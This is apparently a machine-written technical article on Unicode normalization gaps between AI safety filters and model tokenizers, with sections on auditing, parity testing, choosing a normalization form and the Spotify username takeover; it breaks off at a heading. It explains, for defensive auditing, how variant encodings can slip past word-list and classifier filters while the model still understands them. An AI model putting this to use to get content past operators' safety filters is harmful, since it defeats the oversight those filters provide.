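# Unicode normalization gaps between safety filters and language model tokenizers

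## Characters, tokens and where the gap arises

Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number, and it sometimes offers two valid ways to store the same text. Most keyboards produce the é in café as a single character, but a file name copied from a Mac may hold a plain e followed by a separate accent, which software draws on top of the letter. Although the two versions look the same on screen, a program that compares them number by number treats them as different words.

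This matters because companies that offer a language model to the public often put a safety filter in front of it to decide whether a text may pass. A normalization gap arises when the filter and the model differ in which distinctions between characters they treat as significant. The filter may then clear or block a text for reasons that do not apply to what the model reads.

### From code points to tokens

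Each character has a number called a code point, which the Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* defines as any integer from 0 to 10FFFF in hexadecimal. The code point for the letter a is written U+0061. A glyph is the shape a font supplies, and rendering means choosing glyphs and laying them out. One visible shape can stand for several code points. For example, Di Cristofaro (2025), in *Data interference*, finds that the emoji of a face with spiral eyes consists of a face with crossed-out eyes, an invisible joiner and a dizziness symbol.

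To store or send code points, software turns them into bytes. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, spends between one and four bytes on each. The two versions of café come out like this:

| | é as one code point | é as two code points |
|---|---|---|
| Code points | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+00E9 | U+0063 U+0061 U+0066 U+0065 U+0301 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 63 61 66 C3 A9 | 63 61 66 65 CC 81 |
| On screen | café | café |

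Normalization rewrites text so that equivalent encodings become identical. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* page, programs should always treat these two strings as equal, and the easy way to do so is to normalize both before comparing them. The same page attributes the Mac file names to Apple's older file system, which stored them in decomposed form, and to the Finder, which still decomposes them. Devanagari text also has equivalent encodings. *Evaluating In-Context Learning and Retrieval Strategies for Devanagari Post-OCR Correction* (2026) describes normalizing every model output before scoring so that a mismatch between those encodings would not count as a reading error.

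Unicode defines four normalization forms, which differ in how many distinctions between characters they remove. None of them merges letters that only look alike, such as Latin a and Cyrillic а. *Stringalign* (2026) points out this limit for confusable characters in general.

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, called tokens, and replaces each piece with its number. The model uses each number to look up a vector, a list of learned values, and computes with these vectors rather than with the characters. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu et al., 2025) describes the most common tokenization method, byte-pair encoding. Its training starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. To encode a new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

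Since the two cafés have different bytes, the merges run differently. A tokenizer might turn the first into "caf" and "é", and the second into "caf", "e" and a token for the accent. Some tokenizers normalize the text first, which removes the difference. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *TokSuite* that without this step, a vocabulary can even contain two é tokens that look the same and differ only in their bytes. The team running the model may never have decided whether to normalize, because many developers reuse an existing tokenizer. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) criticise this habit in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*.

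### How a filter reaches its verdict

The simplest filters are word lists and the more flexible pattern matchers, which search the text for stored sequences of code points and act on a match. If the list stores café with é as a single code point and the program compares code points directly, the filter will miss café written with e followed by a combining accent.

A trained classifier instead turns the text into numbers, weighs them and gives each possible label a probability. A small, fully specified case comes from *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark and filter for Bangla. Its classifier, trained on 1,664 labelled prompts, computes

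p(y | x) = softmax(Wφ(x) + b)

Here φ(x) is the text as a list of numbers, W and b are learned weights, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. The filter then uses s, the probability of the label "unsafe", and q, which is one minus the highest probability of any label and measures how undecided the classifier is. In the experiments, the filter refuses a prompt if s is at least 0.43, sends it to review if s is lower but q is at least 0.45, and allows everything else.

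Suppose "unsafe" is the most likely label, at 0.40. Then q is 0.60 and the prompt goes to review. The filter would refuse it under the stricter threshold of 0.35 that the project keeps for deployment. Encoding the same words differently can change φ(x), and therefore the probability of "unsafe" and q, and a change of a few hundredths may be enough to alter the outcome.

Larger classifiers have a similar final step. The one in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) runs the prompt through a neural network, pools the results for all tokens into one vector, and then applies a single layer of weights and a softmax. Such a classifier has its own tokenizer, which may differ from the one used by the model it protects.

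A guard model is a language model that judges whether content is safe. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard to label content by reasoning from a policy that the operator supplies (*gpt-oss-safeguard technical report*, 2025). Mozilla.ai's software for running it gives the model the policy as standing instructions (*gpt-oss-safeguard*, Mozilla.ai documentation). The model then reasons about the text and ends its reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. Other guard models return more detail. *ProGuard* (2025) labels a query and, optionally, its answer, and names a category of harm if either is unsafe.

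Classifiers remain useful alongside guard models. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and the guard model can take considerable time and computing power. Someone auditing a service may well find several kinds of filter in sequence, each processing text differently.

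A guard model is the most likely of these filters to handle an unusual spelling, because it learned language in much the same way as the model it protects. However, it may not receive the same text as that model.

### Three readings of one message

Let x be the message as the user sent it. The filter receives f(x) and the model's tokenizer receives g(x), where f and g represent whatever the service does to the text on the way, such as trimming spaces, lowercasing, deleting some characters or normalizing. If the service passes the text to the filter unchanged, f(x) = x. The filter's verdict is V(f(x)), but the operator needs a verdict that is right about g(x) as the model will understand it. A normalization gap exists wherever a difference between f(x) and g(x), or in how the filter and the model read them, can make the verdict wrong.

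f(x) and g(x) can differ without causing a problem. For example, a word list that lowercases its own copy of the text usually does no harm. A gap can also exist when f(x) equals g(x). If the two-piece café reaches both programs unchanged, the word list finds no match, but the model still processes the word correctly. An audit that only compares the two inputs would miss this. A classifier trained on few decomposed accents can also wrongly flag a user's ordinary message in Vietnamese.

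A person sees a third thing, the rendered text r(x). Di Cristofaro, who works on text collections for linguistics, distinguishes what the author wrote, what the reader sees, what the data contains and what the software "sees". One of his test sentences has eight words by a human count, including an emoji and a word in decorative letters. Of three standard text-analysis programs, one counted nine words and the other two counted thirteen. Rendering also varies, since emoji look different from one vendor to the next. A moderator who reviews messages on a screen judges r(x), so the two versions of "café" in the log will look the same to them.

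The gap has two directions, and they call for opposite repairs.

A gap arises when the filter does not normalize a variant encoding that the model can still interpret. For example, a word list can miss "café" when the é is encoded as two characters. The same gap arises when the model's tokenizer normalizes text and the filter does not, because the model then receives a normalized version that the filter never checked.

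**The filter approves a cleaned text while the model receives the original.** Suppose a filter applies a normalization form that removes stylistic differences, turning 10² into 102. The filter then checks a message containing 102, while the model receives 10², which equals 100. Anything else the cleaning step changes or deletes likewise reaches the model unchecked in its original form.

An engineer who finds that the filter misses decomposed or decorative text can easily create another problem by adding a cleaning step to the filter's copy alone. The missed cases disappear from the tests, but the model still gets the raw message, so the two programs receive different text. Sending the cleaned text to both avoids this, but it also removes the difference between 10² and 102 from the model's input.

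### Why the model understands what its tokenizer left alone

In the first direction, an unusual spelling that the filter misses still matters even if the tokenizer does not normalize it. The fragments the model receives are not necessarily meaningless to it, and a filter built on the assumption that they are has a serious flaw.

The fragments usually lose no information. Most of the tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues examined can fall back on single bytes, so any character missing from the vocabulary still reaches the model as a sequence of byte tokens. Many such sequences also appear in the training data, because text from the web is full of typing errors, missing accents, decomposed accents and decorative letters. These turn up in the same kinds of sentence as the standard spellings, so a model trained to predict that text should learn that the two versions of café behave alike. *Typoglycemia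 under the Hood* (2025) reviews research consistent with this account, which found that training on noisy text reduces the damage that misspellings do and that GPT-4, by now an old model, already came close to human resilience.

A small Portuguese model shows how accuracy can fall when a model trained only on normalized text receives unnormalized text. The tokenizer of *Manacá-1B* (2026) normalized and lowercased all text during training, so the model never saw a capital letter. When the developers converted the model to another file format, the conversion dropped the normalizer without warning. Accuracy on LAMBADA-PT, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 25.0 without the normalizer and 45.3 with it restored, using the same model weights. Most models, by contrast, learned from unnormalized text. Ten of the 14 tokenizers in *TokSuite* apply no Unicode normalization.

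Models can also handle text split into tokens in ways they never saw in training. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 20 benchmarks, changing the tokenization but not the text. With random splits, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct 73.1%. With the text split into single characters, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

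In a follow-up test, the Llama model was 92.0% accurate at repeating words that had been split into tokens in an unusual way. But when asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair, one split this way and one actually misspelled, it did little better than chance. This suggests that it recognised the unusually split words but treated them as misspellings.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models text split into single characters. They checked at each layer whether the model's internal state pointed to the whole-word tokens it would normally have received. At the best layer, between 51% and 97% of those tokens were recoverable, depending on the model and the test. They then deleted the recovered words from the internal state. Performance fell sharply when the deletion began in the early layers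 and hardly at all when it began late, which is good evidence that the models rebuild words early and then rely on them.

Both studies changed how software cuts the text but not its characters, so they support the point about unusual characters only indirectly. Altıntaş and colleagues did change the characters, and their models clearly understood the text only partially. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters that differed only in their tokenizers, and tested them on questions written in decorative Unicode letters. On average the models lost 53% of their accuracy, which would reduce a score of 80% to about 38%. Much larger commercial models were only modestly more robust across the whole benchmark. Language also matters, since *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B's tokenizer normally cuts Bengali,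 Tamil and several other languages almost into single characters.

Even if a model understands only some messages, the filter has to judge those correctly, and the operator cannot know in advance which they are. Zheng and colleagues also found that the stronger of their three models coped better, so a word list that seemed adequate for an older model may not be enough for its successor.

A filter's input still needs normalizing even if the model's tokenizer normalizes text. The one model in *TokSuite* whose tokenizer removes differences of style lost only 11% of its accuracy on decorative letters. But the tokenizer normalizes only the model's copy of the message, so a filter without the same step still receives the decorative letters.

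## Finding out what each component reads

An audit for normalization gaps starts with a list of every component that handles a message on its way to the model. In a chat service, the list might include the web page or app, the gateway that accepts requests, each safety filter, the template that adds the operator's instructions, and the inference engine (the server software that runs the model). The model's tokenizer is usually part of the engine, and a filter that uses a trained model has its own tokenizer. Text from uploaded files, web searches and other tools needs separate entries because it may skip steps that a typed message goes through.

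For each program, the auditor records its version, where its text comes from, what it changes, and whether it passes the changed text on. If a filter lowercases a private copy of a message and a gateway lowercases the message itself, only the gateway changes what the model receives. Alqahtani and colleagues similarly ask tokenizer developers to document their text-cleaning rules, make them reproducible, and apply them consistently.

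Documentation covers much of this, but the running service may differ from it. The auditor can send a harmless test string through the service and log it at every boundary as a list of code points. At the last boundary, the text has already become token numbers. *Tokenization Gotchas*, a practitioner's note, recommends decoding those numbers back into text immediately before the model processes them. In its example, a training library turned a short text into tokens 6504, 13 and 32001, while the server produced only 6504 and 32001. Decoding the server's tokens showed that a line break was missing.

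The auditor can then compare the two sides. As before, f(x) is the filter input and g(x) is the model input for a message x. Either tokenizer may go on to clean the text itself. Call that cleaning n_F on the filter's side and n_M on the model's side. The texts to compare are

n_F(f(x)) and n_M(g(x))

A word list has no tokenizer, so for a word list n_F changes nothing.

The order of the steps also matters, because the filter's verdict doesn't cover changes a program makes to the message after approval. *Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) recommends treating decoded or transformed content as untrusted until the system has classified it again. It also recommends labeling each piece of text with its origin and adding checks before a model's output can affect plans, tools or memory. For a normalization audit, this means rerunning the filter after any later rewrite and logging which program made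 it. These are design principles, and Schwarz notes that the companion design built on them still needs an empirical evaluation.

### Tokenizer families and their cleaning rules

Many open models come with a tokenizer.json file, which can be loaded with the tokenizer library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The file may contain a normalizer, which rewrites the text before the tokenizer splits it. Hugging Face's *Components* explains that the library tracks which original characters each token came from, so an auditor can trace a strange token back to the message.

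Hugging Face's *Normalizers* lists the available steps, which include the four Unicode normalization forms, lowercasing, accent removal, and replacement of any pattern the developer chooses. A file can chain several steps, which run in the order given. The order can change the result because the accent remover deletes separate accent marks and so normally needs a decomposing step before it. The function `normalize_str` returns a normalizer's output for a given string, so an auditor can test a model's cleaning rules without running the model.

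**WordPiece** is the method used by BERT, an older language model that developers have used to build many text classifiers. BERT's normalizer removes control characters, converts all white space to ordinary spaces, puts spaces around Chinese characters and, by default, lowercases the text. The lowercase setting also determines whether accents are removed, unless the file has a separate setting for them. By default, "Héllo WORLD" becomes "hello world". The source code in Docs.rs' *tokenizers 0.22.2* treats tabs and line breaks as white space, although they are control characters, so they become spaces instead of being removed.

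The tokenizer then takes each word and finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches its beginning, then the longest that matches what remains, and so on. If it reaches a character that no entry covers, it discards the pieces it has found and replaces the whole word with the unknown token, a placeholder for text outside the vocabulary. One unfamiliar character can therefore hide an entire word from a classifier. Unrelated words containing such characters all become the same placeholder, so the classifier can classify them only by the surrounding text.

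**SentencePiece** is a tokenizer library from Google that can train several kinds of tokenizer. One of them, Unigram, assigns each vocabulary entry a probability and chooses the most probable way to cut up the text. SentencePiece's *Use custom normalization rule* lists the cleaning rules a developer can select when training:

| Rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| nmt_nfkc (default) | NFKC, with extra cleaning around spaces |
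| nfkc | NFKC |
| nmt_nfkc_cf | The default rule plus case folding, which mostly means lowercasing |
| nfkc_cf | NFKC plus case folding |
| identity | No normalization |

NFKC is the Unicode form that composes accents and removes stylistic differences, such as ligatures and full-width letters. A developer can also write a custom table that replaces or deletes chosen sequences. SentencePiece saves the selected rule in the model file, so two models that use SentencePiece may normalize text differently. The spm_normalize command applies the rule from a given model file and prints the result.

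SentencePiece's developers also warn that their version of NFKC leaves some sequences unnormalized. An operator who puts a standard NFKC function in front of the filter may therefore give it slightly different text from what such a model receives. Running the rule from the tokenizer's own file is a safer way to match the model's input.

**Byte-level byte-pair encoding** has all 256 byte values in its vocabulary, so it can represent any input without an unknown token. The name describes how the tokenizer splits text, so readers can't tell from it whether the tokenizer normalizes the text first. For example, a tokenizer.json file can tell the tokenizer to apply NFC before it converts the text to bytes.

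Pieces from a byte-level tokenizer often look damaged when printed because the tokenizer represents each byte by a visible character. For example, é takes two bytes, so it appears as Ã©. A user in the forum thread *Inconsistent, mojibaked tokenization in some but not all Huggingface tokenizers* saw pieces like these and suspected a missing cleaning step, but a reply noted that they had little effect on the decoded text. An auditor should decode the pieces before reporting a fault.

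### One string through three tokenizers

The string "ﬁne café ＯＫ" begins with the single-character ligature ﬁ (U+FB01), has é as one code point (U+00E9), and ends with two full-width letters (U+FF2F and U+FF2B), a style common in East Asian text. This example assumes that each tokenizer's vocabulary contains "fine", "café" and "OK" in the form its own cleaning produces, but neither the ligature nor the full-width letters. The byte-level vocabulary also contains "ne" and all 256 individual bytes.

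| Part of the string | WordPiece with BERT's lowercasing normalizer | SentencePiece with its default rule | Byte-level byte-pair encoding, no normalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ﬁne | unknown token | ▁fine | ï, ¬, ģ, ne |
| café | cafe | ▁café | ĠcafÃ© |
| ＯＫ | unknown token | ▁OK | Ġ, ï, ¼, ¯, ï, ¼, « |

The symbols ▁ and Ġ stand for a space. BERT's normalizer removes the accent and lowercases the full-width letters, but it keeps them full-width and leaves the ligature unchanged. SentencePiece produces the same three tokens as for the plain text "fine café OK". The byte-level tokenizer keeps every distinction in the original and produces twelve tokens, compared with three for the plain text.

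If the filter is the WordPiece classifier and the model uses the byte-level tokenizer, the filter recognises one of the three words, while the model receives all the information. If the filter is a word list containing "fine" and the model uses SentencePiece, the filter finds no match, but the model receives "fine". Real vocabularies are much larger and may include some of these characters, so the auditor should repeat the exercise with the actual files.

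### When two servers run the same model

A tokenizer.json file describes normalization steps, but the inference engine has to apply them. An engine that loads the file through Hugging Face's library applies them. Other engines have their own tokenizer code, which the auditor needs to read or test. For servers such as vLLM or SGLang, the auditor also needs to check which library loads the tokenizer in the installed version, and with which settings.

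llama.cpp, an engine popular for running models on ordinary computers, has its own code. In a 2026 version of llama.cpp's *llama-vocab.cpp*, the treatment of Unicode depends on the tokenizer family:

- For byte-pair models, the code splits the text with patterns and merges the pieces, without a Unicode normalization step.
- For WordPiece models, it always lowercases the text and applies a form of NFD, the form that separates letters from their accents. The contributor iamlemec (2024), in *Improve BERT tokenization for accented characters and non-latin scripts*, added this step to strip accents.
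- For Unigram models, it applies the character map that SentencePiece stored in the model file. Characters outside the vocabulary become unknown tokens, and several in a row become a single one.

The declarations in llama.cpp's *unicode.h* also suggest this, since NFD is the only normalization form the file declares a function for. Suppose a byte-pair model's tokenizer.json specifies NFC and a user sends café with the accent as a separate code point. Hugging Face's library would combine the e and the accent into é before tokenizing, while this version of llama.cpp would leave them separate, so the same model weights would receive different tokens. A WordPiece model trained to distinguish capitals has a similar problem, because this version of llama.cpp lowercases all WordPiece input.

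Such differences can spread to other products and change with an update. Version 0.5.13 of Ollama, a program for running models locally, included llama.cpp's tokenizer code. A later change to llama.cpp, *vocab : refactor normalizer flags into options struct, add strip_accents*, reorganised the normalizer settings and added one for stripping accents. An operator who installs a new build for speed may therefore also change how the model receives accented text.

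Microsoft's tokenizer library for .NET is stricter. According to the comments in *SentencePieceNormalizationStep.cs*, it runs the chain of normalization steps from tokenizer.json so that Unigram models match the reference implementation. If the chain contains a step the library does not support, loading fails with an error, because the developers preferred that to "silently mis-tokenizing". This is much better for an audit, since a missing normalizer otherwise shows up only as worse results. The Portuguese model Manacá-1B lost its normalizer this way during a file conversion.

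Even a careful port can differ slightly from the original. Hugging Face's documentation implies that its accent remover works only on accents that an earlier step has separated, whereas Microsoft's version separates them itself. If a file specifies only accent removal, Microsoft's .NET library would turn a composed café into cafe, but Hugging Face's library would apparently leave it unchanged. The two libraries also seem to differ in how they handle the null character, an invisible control code. In an example from Hugging Face, the Nmt normalizer replaces it with a space, but Microsoft's port of Nmt has no rule for it. Testing both libraries would show whether the code or the documentation is at fault.

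Other projects make promises that an operator can test:

- Cuenca (2026), in *Swift Transformers matches Hugging Face tokenizers byte-for-byte*, announced that version 1.3.3 of a library for Apple's Swift language matches the reference on combined Korean characters, Japanese voiced kana and emoji. Anyone running an older version should test those cases.
- The developers of IREE, a compiler and runtime for machine-learning models, state that its tokenizer gives the same output as the reference implementations for tokenizer.json files and for OpenAI's tiktoken format.
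- OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running models, includes prepared Unicode normalization tables and regenerates them only if the person building it switches that option on. Its tables may therefore come from a different Unicode version than those elsewhere in the service.

Differences can also arise when the engine loads the vocabulary, before it receives any message. In 2024, developers investigating a crash in a Swift program found that the vocabulary of Gemma, an open model from Google, had two entries that both looked like #, one of which contained an extra invisible character. The program apparently treated the two as the same string and lost one of them, as the developers reported on GitHub in *LLMEval crashing due to force unwrapping of optional in token decode*.

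A tokenizer sometimes has two reference implementations. llama.cpp's *test tokenizer random* reports that Hugging Face's library and SentencePiece split long runs of spaces differently for Gemma, and it follows SentencePiece. The audit record should therefore name the reference implementation and its version.

### What an operator can know about a closed model

Not every developer publishes its tokenizer. *A new lens on Tokenizer Quality* (2024) examined models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and found that many of their tokenizers were unavailable because of closed licences. The 58 models it could analyse shared 13 distinct tokenizers, so one set of test results may apply to several open models if their engines and settings also match.

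OpenAI publishes some of its tokenizers in the tiktoken format. An operator can use them to see how a string would be split into tokens, but they do not show what OpenAI's servers do to a message before tokenizing it. Unless a provider documents that step, the audit record should list it as unknown, and the operator should not assume that the provider normalizes anything.

If two messages differ only in how one word is encoded and the provider reports different token counts for them, the service did not make the encodings identical before tokenizing. Equal counts are inconclusive, because different token sequences can have the same length.

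### Parity tests

A parity test runs the same strings through two programs and checks whether both treat them alike. Comparing an engine with the reference tokenizer is straightforward because both use the same vocabulary and should produce identical token IDs. llama.cpp's *vocab : add Carbon-3B (HybridDNATokenizer) support*, which added a model that handles DNA sequences, reports an exact match with the original Python tokenizer on all 19 test strings. The strings included edge cases such as an empty DNA section, an unclosed DNA section, and letters that do not occur in DNA.

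A list that short catches only the faults that someone anticipated, so llama.cpp also has a test that generates random strings. IREE's repository contains similar tests. An operator can use a fixed list to check for known problems and random text to look for others.

The auditor can test each component with pairs of strings that differ only in encoding or style, such as the two versions of café, and check whether the component distinguishes them. Token numbers can't be compared directly between a filter and a model because the two usually have different vocabularies. The model or a classifier treats a pair as the same if its own tokenizer produces the same token numbers for both strings. A word list treats a pair as the same if it finds the same matches in both. To test a word list, the auditor can add a harmless word such as café to a test copy of the list.

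| Filter treats the pair as | Model's tokenizer treats the pair as | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| the same | the same | Nothing for this pair |
| different | the same | Give the filter the normalization that the model's tokenizer applies |
| the same | different | Check what the filter's cleaning removes, because the model still receives it |
| different | different | Check the filter's verdict on both strings |

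The last row does not count as a pass, because the model may still interpret both strings correctly. Identical verdicts are also weak evidence, since a classifier can label two harmless strings "safe" after processing very different tokens. The test should therefore save the normalized text, the tokens and the classifier's scores along with the verdict.

A useful set of harmless strings would cover:

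- composed and decomposed accents, including Vietnamese
- ligatures, full-width letters and superscripts
- capital letters, runs of spaces, tabs and line breaks
- Korean syllables, Japanese voiced kana and emoji made of several code points
- a byte order mark, an invisible character that some programs put at the start of a file
- bytes that are not valid UTF-8.

The last two items matter because an engine can change them outside the normalizer in tokenizer.json. In llama.cpp, for instance, the code for the PLaMo-2 tokenizer skips a byte order mark at the start of a text, and the Unigram code replaces invalid bytes with a standard replacement character.

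The operator should rerun the tests whenever the model, the filter, the inference engine, the prompt template or any library that normalizes text changes. The operator should also rerun them after converting the model to another file format, even if the weights stay the same. When llama.cpp's developers fixed the handling of HTML tags and repeated spaces in Gemma, users had to reconvert their model files to get the fix. An operator who updated only the engine would have kept the fault, but a parity test on the file in use would have found it.

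## Choosing a normalization form

When a parity test shows that the model's tokenizer treats two encodings as the same but the filter does not, the usual fix is to normalize the text before filtering it. Unicode has four normalization forms, based on two definitions of equivalent text. A filter that uses the wrong definition can misread ordinary messages.

### Two kinds of equivalence

Two sequences of code points are **canonically equivalent** if they represent the same character and should always look and behave alike, as with the two versions of café. *Unicode Normalization Forms* (Unicode Consortium, 2025) gives other examples, including accents stored in a different order, Korean syllables stored whole or as separate letters, and duplicates such as the ohm sign, which is equivalent to the Greek capital omega.

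**Compatibility equivalence** is looser and links characters that have the same basic identity but may look or behave differently, such as a ligature and its separate letters, a circled digit and a plain one, or a no-break space and an ordinary space. The difference can be decorative or carry meaning.

The Unicode Consortium's *Conformance* sets out the rules for software that follows the standard. A program may not assume that another program will distinguish canonically equivalent texts. A gateway can therefore replace one version of café with the other and still follow the standard, so a filter is unreliable if its verdict depends on the difference. Replacing text with a compatibility equivalent, however, counts as changing its interpretation.

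### How the algorithm works

In the names of the forms, D stands for decomposed, C for composed and K for compatibility. The Vietnamese letter ệ, as in Việt, illustrates all the steps when a message stores it as ê (U+00EA) followed by a separate dot below (U+0323).

1. **Decompose.** The program looks up each character in Unicode's data files and replaces it with its parts, repeating this until nothing splits further. Here ê becomes e and a circumflex, which gives U+0065 U+0302 U+0323. For NFKC and NFKD, the program also applies the compatibility mappings in this step.
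2. **Order the combining marks.** Every code point has a number called its combining class. Letters have class 0 and stay where they are. Ordinary accents above a letter have class 230, and those below it have class 220. The program swaps two neighbouring marks if the first has the higher class, so the dot moves ahead of the circumflex: U+0065 U+0323 U+0302. NFD and NFKD stop here.
3. **Recompose.** For NFC and NFKC, the program goes through the text from left to right and tries to merge each character with the last class-0 character before it. The e and the dot become ẹ (U+1EB9), which then merges with the circumflex to give ệ (U+1EC7).

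Marks of the same class keep their order, because the order determines how they stack on the letter. A mark can merge with its letter even when another mark comes between them, as long as the mark in between has a lower, nonzero class. For example, z followed by a cedilla and an acute accent becomes ź followed by a cedilla.

NFC's final composition step does not restore every character that was decomposed or replaced. The ohm sign becomes omega under every form, and the Devanagari letter क़ (U+0958) always becomes two code points, even under NFC. A Hindi word stored in a word list with U+0958 can never match normalized text, so the operator has to normalize the list the same way as the messages.

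### Six characters under the four forms

| Character | NFC | NFD | NFKC | NFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é (U+00E9) | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+0301 |
| ﬁ, ligature (U+FB01) | U+FB01 | U+FB01 | U+0066 U+0069 | U+0066 U+0069 |
| Ｋ, full-width (U+FF2B) | U+FF2B | U+FF2B | U+004B | U+004B |
| ², superscript (U+00B2) | U+00B2 | U+00B2 | U+0032 | U+0032 |
| 𝔗, mathematical letter (U+1D517) | U+1D517 | U+1D517 | U+0054 | U+0054 |
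| ẛ, long s with dot above (U+1E9B) | U+1E9B | U+017F U+0307 | U+1E61 | U+0073 U+0307 |

The long s with a dot is one of only three characters that come out differently under all four forms, according to the Unicode Consortium. This makes it useful for testing which form a program applies. Tests in Mozilla's code for ICU4X, a Unicode library, cover some of the same distinctions by checking that NFD splits ệ into three code points and leaves the fi ligature whole.

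Unicode's data files also label many compatibility mappings by type. For instance, the character database of the Institute of the Estonian Language lists the decomposition of ² as `<super> 0032`. Developers can use these labels to apply some mappings and leave out others.

### What speaks for each form in a filter

**NFC** is a sensible default for text that a classifier or guard model will process. The Unicode Consortium recommends it for general text, and *Stringalign* describes it as likely to suit most research uses. Much web text is already in NFC, so the training data of a classifier trained on it contains mostly composed accents, and normalizing to NFC leaves most messages unchanged. ASCII text doesn't change under any of the forms. NFC also takes little computing time, because a program can usually confirm that text is already in NFC by quickly checking each character.

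NFC replaces some duplicate Chinese characters with their standard counterparts, which erases small differences in shape that may matter in a person's name. Its main weakness in a filter is that it leaves ligatures, full-width letters and mathematical letters unchanged. If the model's tokenizer applies NFKC, as SentencePiece does by default, a filter that uses NFC checks different text from what the model receives whenever these characters appear.

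**NFKC** removes most of those differences. The Consortium prefers it for identifiers such as usernames, especially where security is a concern. *Let’s talk about usernames* gives the same advice and points out that Django, a Python web framework, already applies NFKC in its form for creating users.

The Unicode Consortium warns that the K forms "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", which includes chat messages. One reason is that these forms remove superscripts, so 10² becomes 102, a risk that Dürst (2014) also notes in *Equivalence, Mapping, and Normalization*. NFKC also turns "1¼ tablets" into "11⁄4 tablets", which is eleven quarters instead of five. A filter that judges medical questions could then block a safe dose or approve a dangerous one.

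NFKC also leaves some variant characters unchanged. Dürst notes that it converts ④ to 4 but not the very similar ➃, because Unicode defines a mapping only for the first. NFKC can also lengthen text far more than NFC, which never makes a text more than three times as long. For example, the Arabic character U+FDFA, which stands for a whole phrase, expands to 18 code points. If a classifier reads only the first few hundred tokens of a message, this expansion can push the end of the message past that limit, so the operator should check the length again after normalizing.

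**NFD and NFKD** are most useful inside a program, for example before a step that strips accents. Under NFD, café starts with the plain letters c, a, f and e, so a word filter that searches for the pattern "cafe" will find it, but it won't under NFC. Matching the unaccented spelling helps with languages whose speakers often leave accents out, but it can also confuse unrelated words. Dürst also warns that ≮ decomposes into an ordinary < and a combining stroke, and a program that parses markup might take the < for the start of a tag.

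No normalization form merges look-alike letters such as Latin a and Cyrillic а, so a filter needs skeletons to match them. The next section covers skeletons, including the characters on which their data disagrees with NFKC.

A filter could take a middle course between NFC and NFKC by applying only the width mappings and then NFC. This would turn ＯＫ into OK but leave 10² unchanged. Adding the font mappings would also turn 𝔗 into T, although mathematicians use such letters to tell variables apart. Dürst describes PRECIS, a framework for internationalized identifiers from the internet standards body IETF, which also maps full-width and half-width characters in a separate step from normalization.

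How much normalization should remove depends on the type of filter. For a word list, NFKC on both the list and a private copy of the message is usually reasonable, because the main drawback is an occasional false match. Classifiers and guard models evaluate meaning, so NFC suits them better unless the protected model's tokenizer removes more. Where decorative text is common, the operator can run the classifier on both the NFC and NFKC versions and act on the stricter result. This doubles the computation and will probably produce more false alarms.

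### Applying a form twice

Normalizing a text that is already in a given form changes nothing:

NFC(NFC(x)) = NFC(x)

All four normalization forms are idempotent, meaning that normalizing text to the same form a second time doesn't change it. A gateway and a filter can therefore both apply NFC without their teams having to coordinate. A few rare sequences were exceptions in versions of Unicode before 4.1, until a correction to the standard fixed them.

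The Unicode Consortium shows that applying any chain of normalization forms gives the same result as applying a single form. That form is a K form if any step was a K form, and it composes if the last step composes. An operator can therefore put NFC in front of a tokenizer that applies standard NFKC without changing what the model receives. Once a program has applied NFKC, though, no later step can restore the superscripts.

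These guarantees cover only the normalization forms themselves. Dürst warns that combining two idempotent functions can produce one that is not idempotent. For example, a filter that lowercases text and then applies NFKC turns ㎒, a single character for megahertz, into MHz. Lowercasing leaves the character unchanged, and NFKC then replaces it with letters that include capitals. The filter produces mhz only on a second pass, so a lowercase word list would miss the result of the first.

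### The Spotify account takeovers

A failure of this kind let people take over accounts at Spotify, which described the incident years later, in 2013. Spotify converted each username to a standard form so that BigBird and bigbird could not belong to different people. An attacker signed up with the victim's name in superscript capitals. The conversion turned this into BIGBIRD, which nobody had taken, so the registration succeeded.

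The attacker then asked for a password reset, and the service sent the link to the new account's email address. When the attacker used the link, the service ran the conversion again. This time BIGBIRD became bigbird, so the service set the new password on the victim's account.

Spotify took the rule from nodeprep, a published method for usernames in the chat protocol XMPP, and used the implementation in the Python library Twisted. Nodeprep covered only characters in Unicode 3.2, for which its tables gave the final result in one pass. That version did not include the superscript capitals. With Python 2.4, Twisted correctly rejected characters outside Unicode 3.2 with an error. A change to the character data module in Python 2.5 removed the error, and Twisted then returned a half-converted name instead. Twisted fixed the fault in version 11.0.0.

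Spotify closed account creation for a few hours, then accepted a new name only if the conversion left it unchanged. For the permanent fix, it ran the conversion twice and rejected any name whose two results differed. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions* still refers readers to Spotify's write-up of the incident.

The same mistake in a chat service would create a normalization gap. If the gateway cleans each message and the filter cleans it again with the same function, the filter checks text that has been cleaned twice, while the model receives text that has been cleaned once. An operator can look for this mistake by running the whole cleaning function twice on every test string and reporting any that change the second time. Since the fault at Spotify appeared with an upgrade, this test belongs with those the operator reruns after every update.

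### Case folding and NFKC_Casefold

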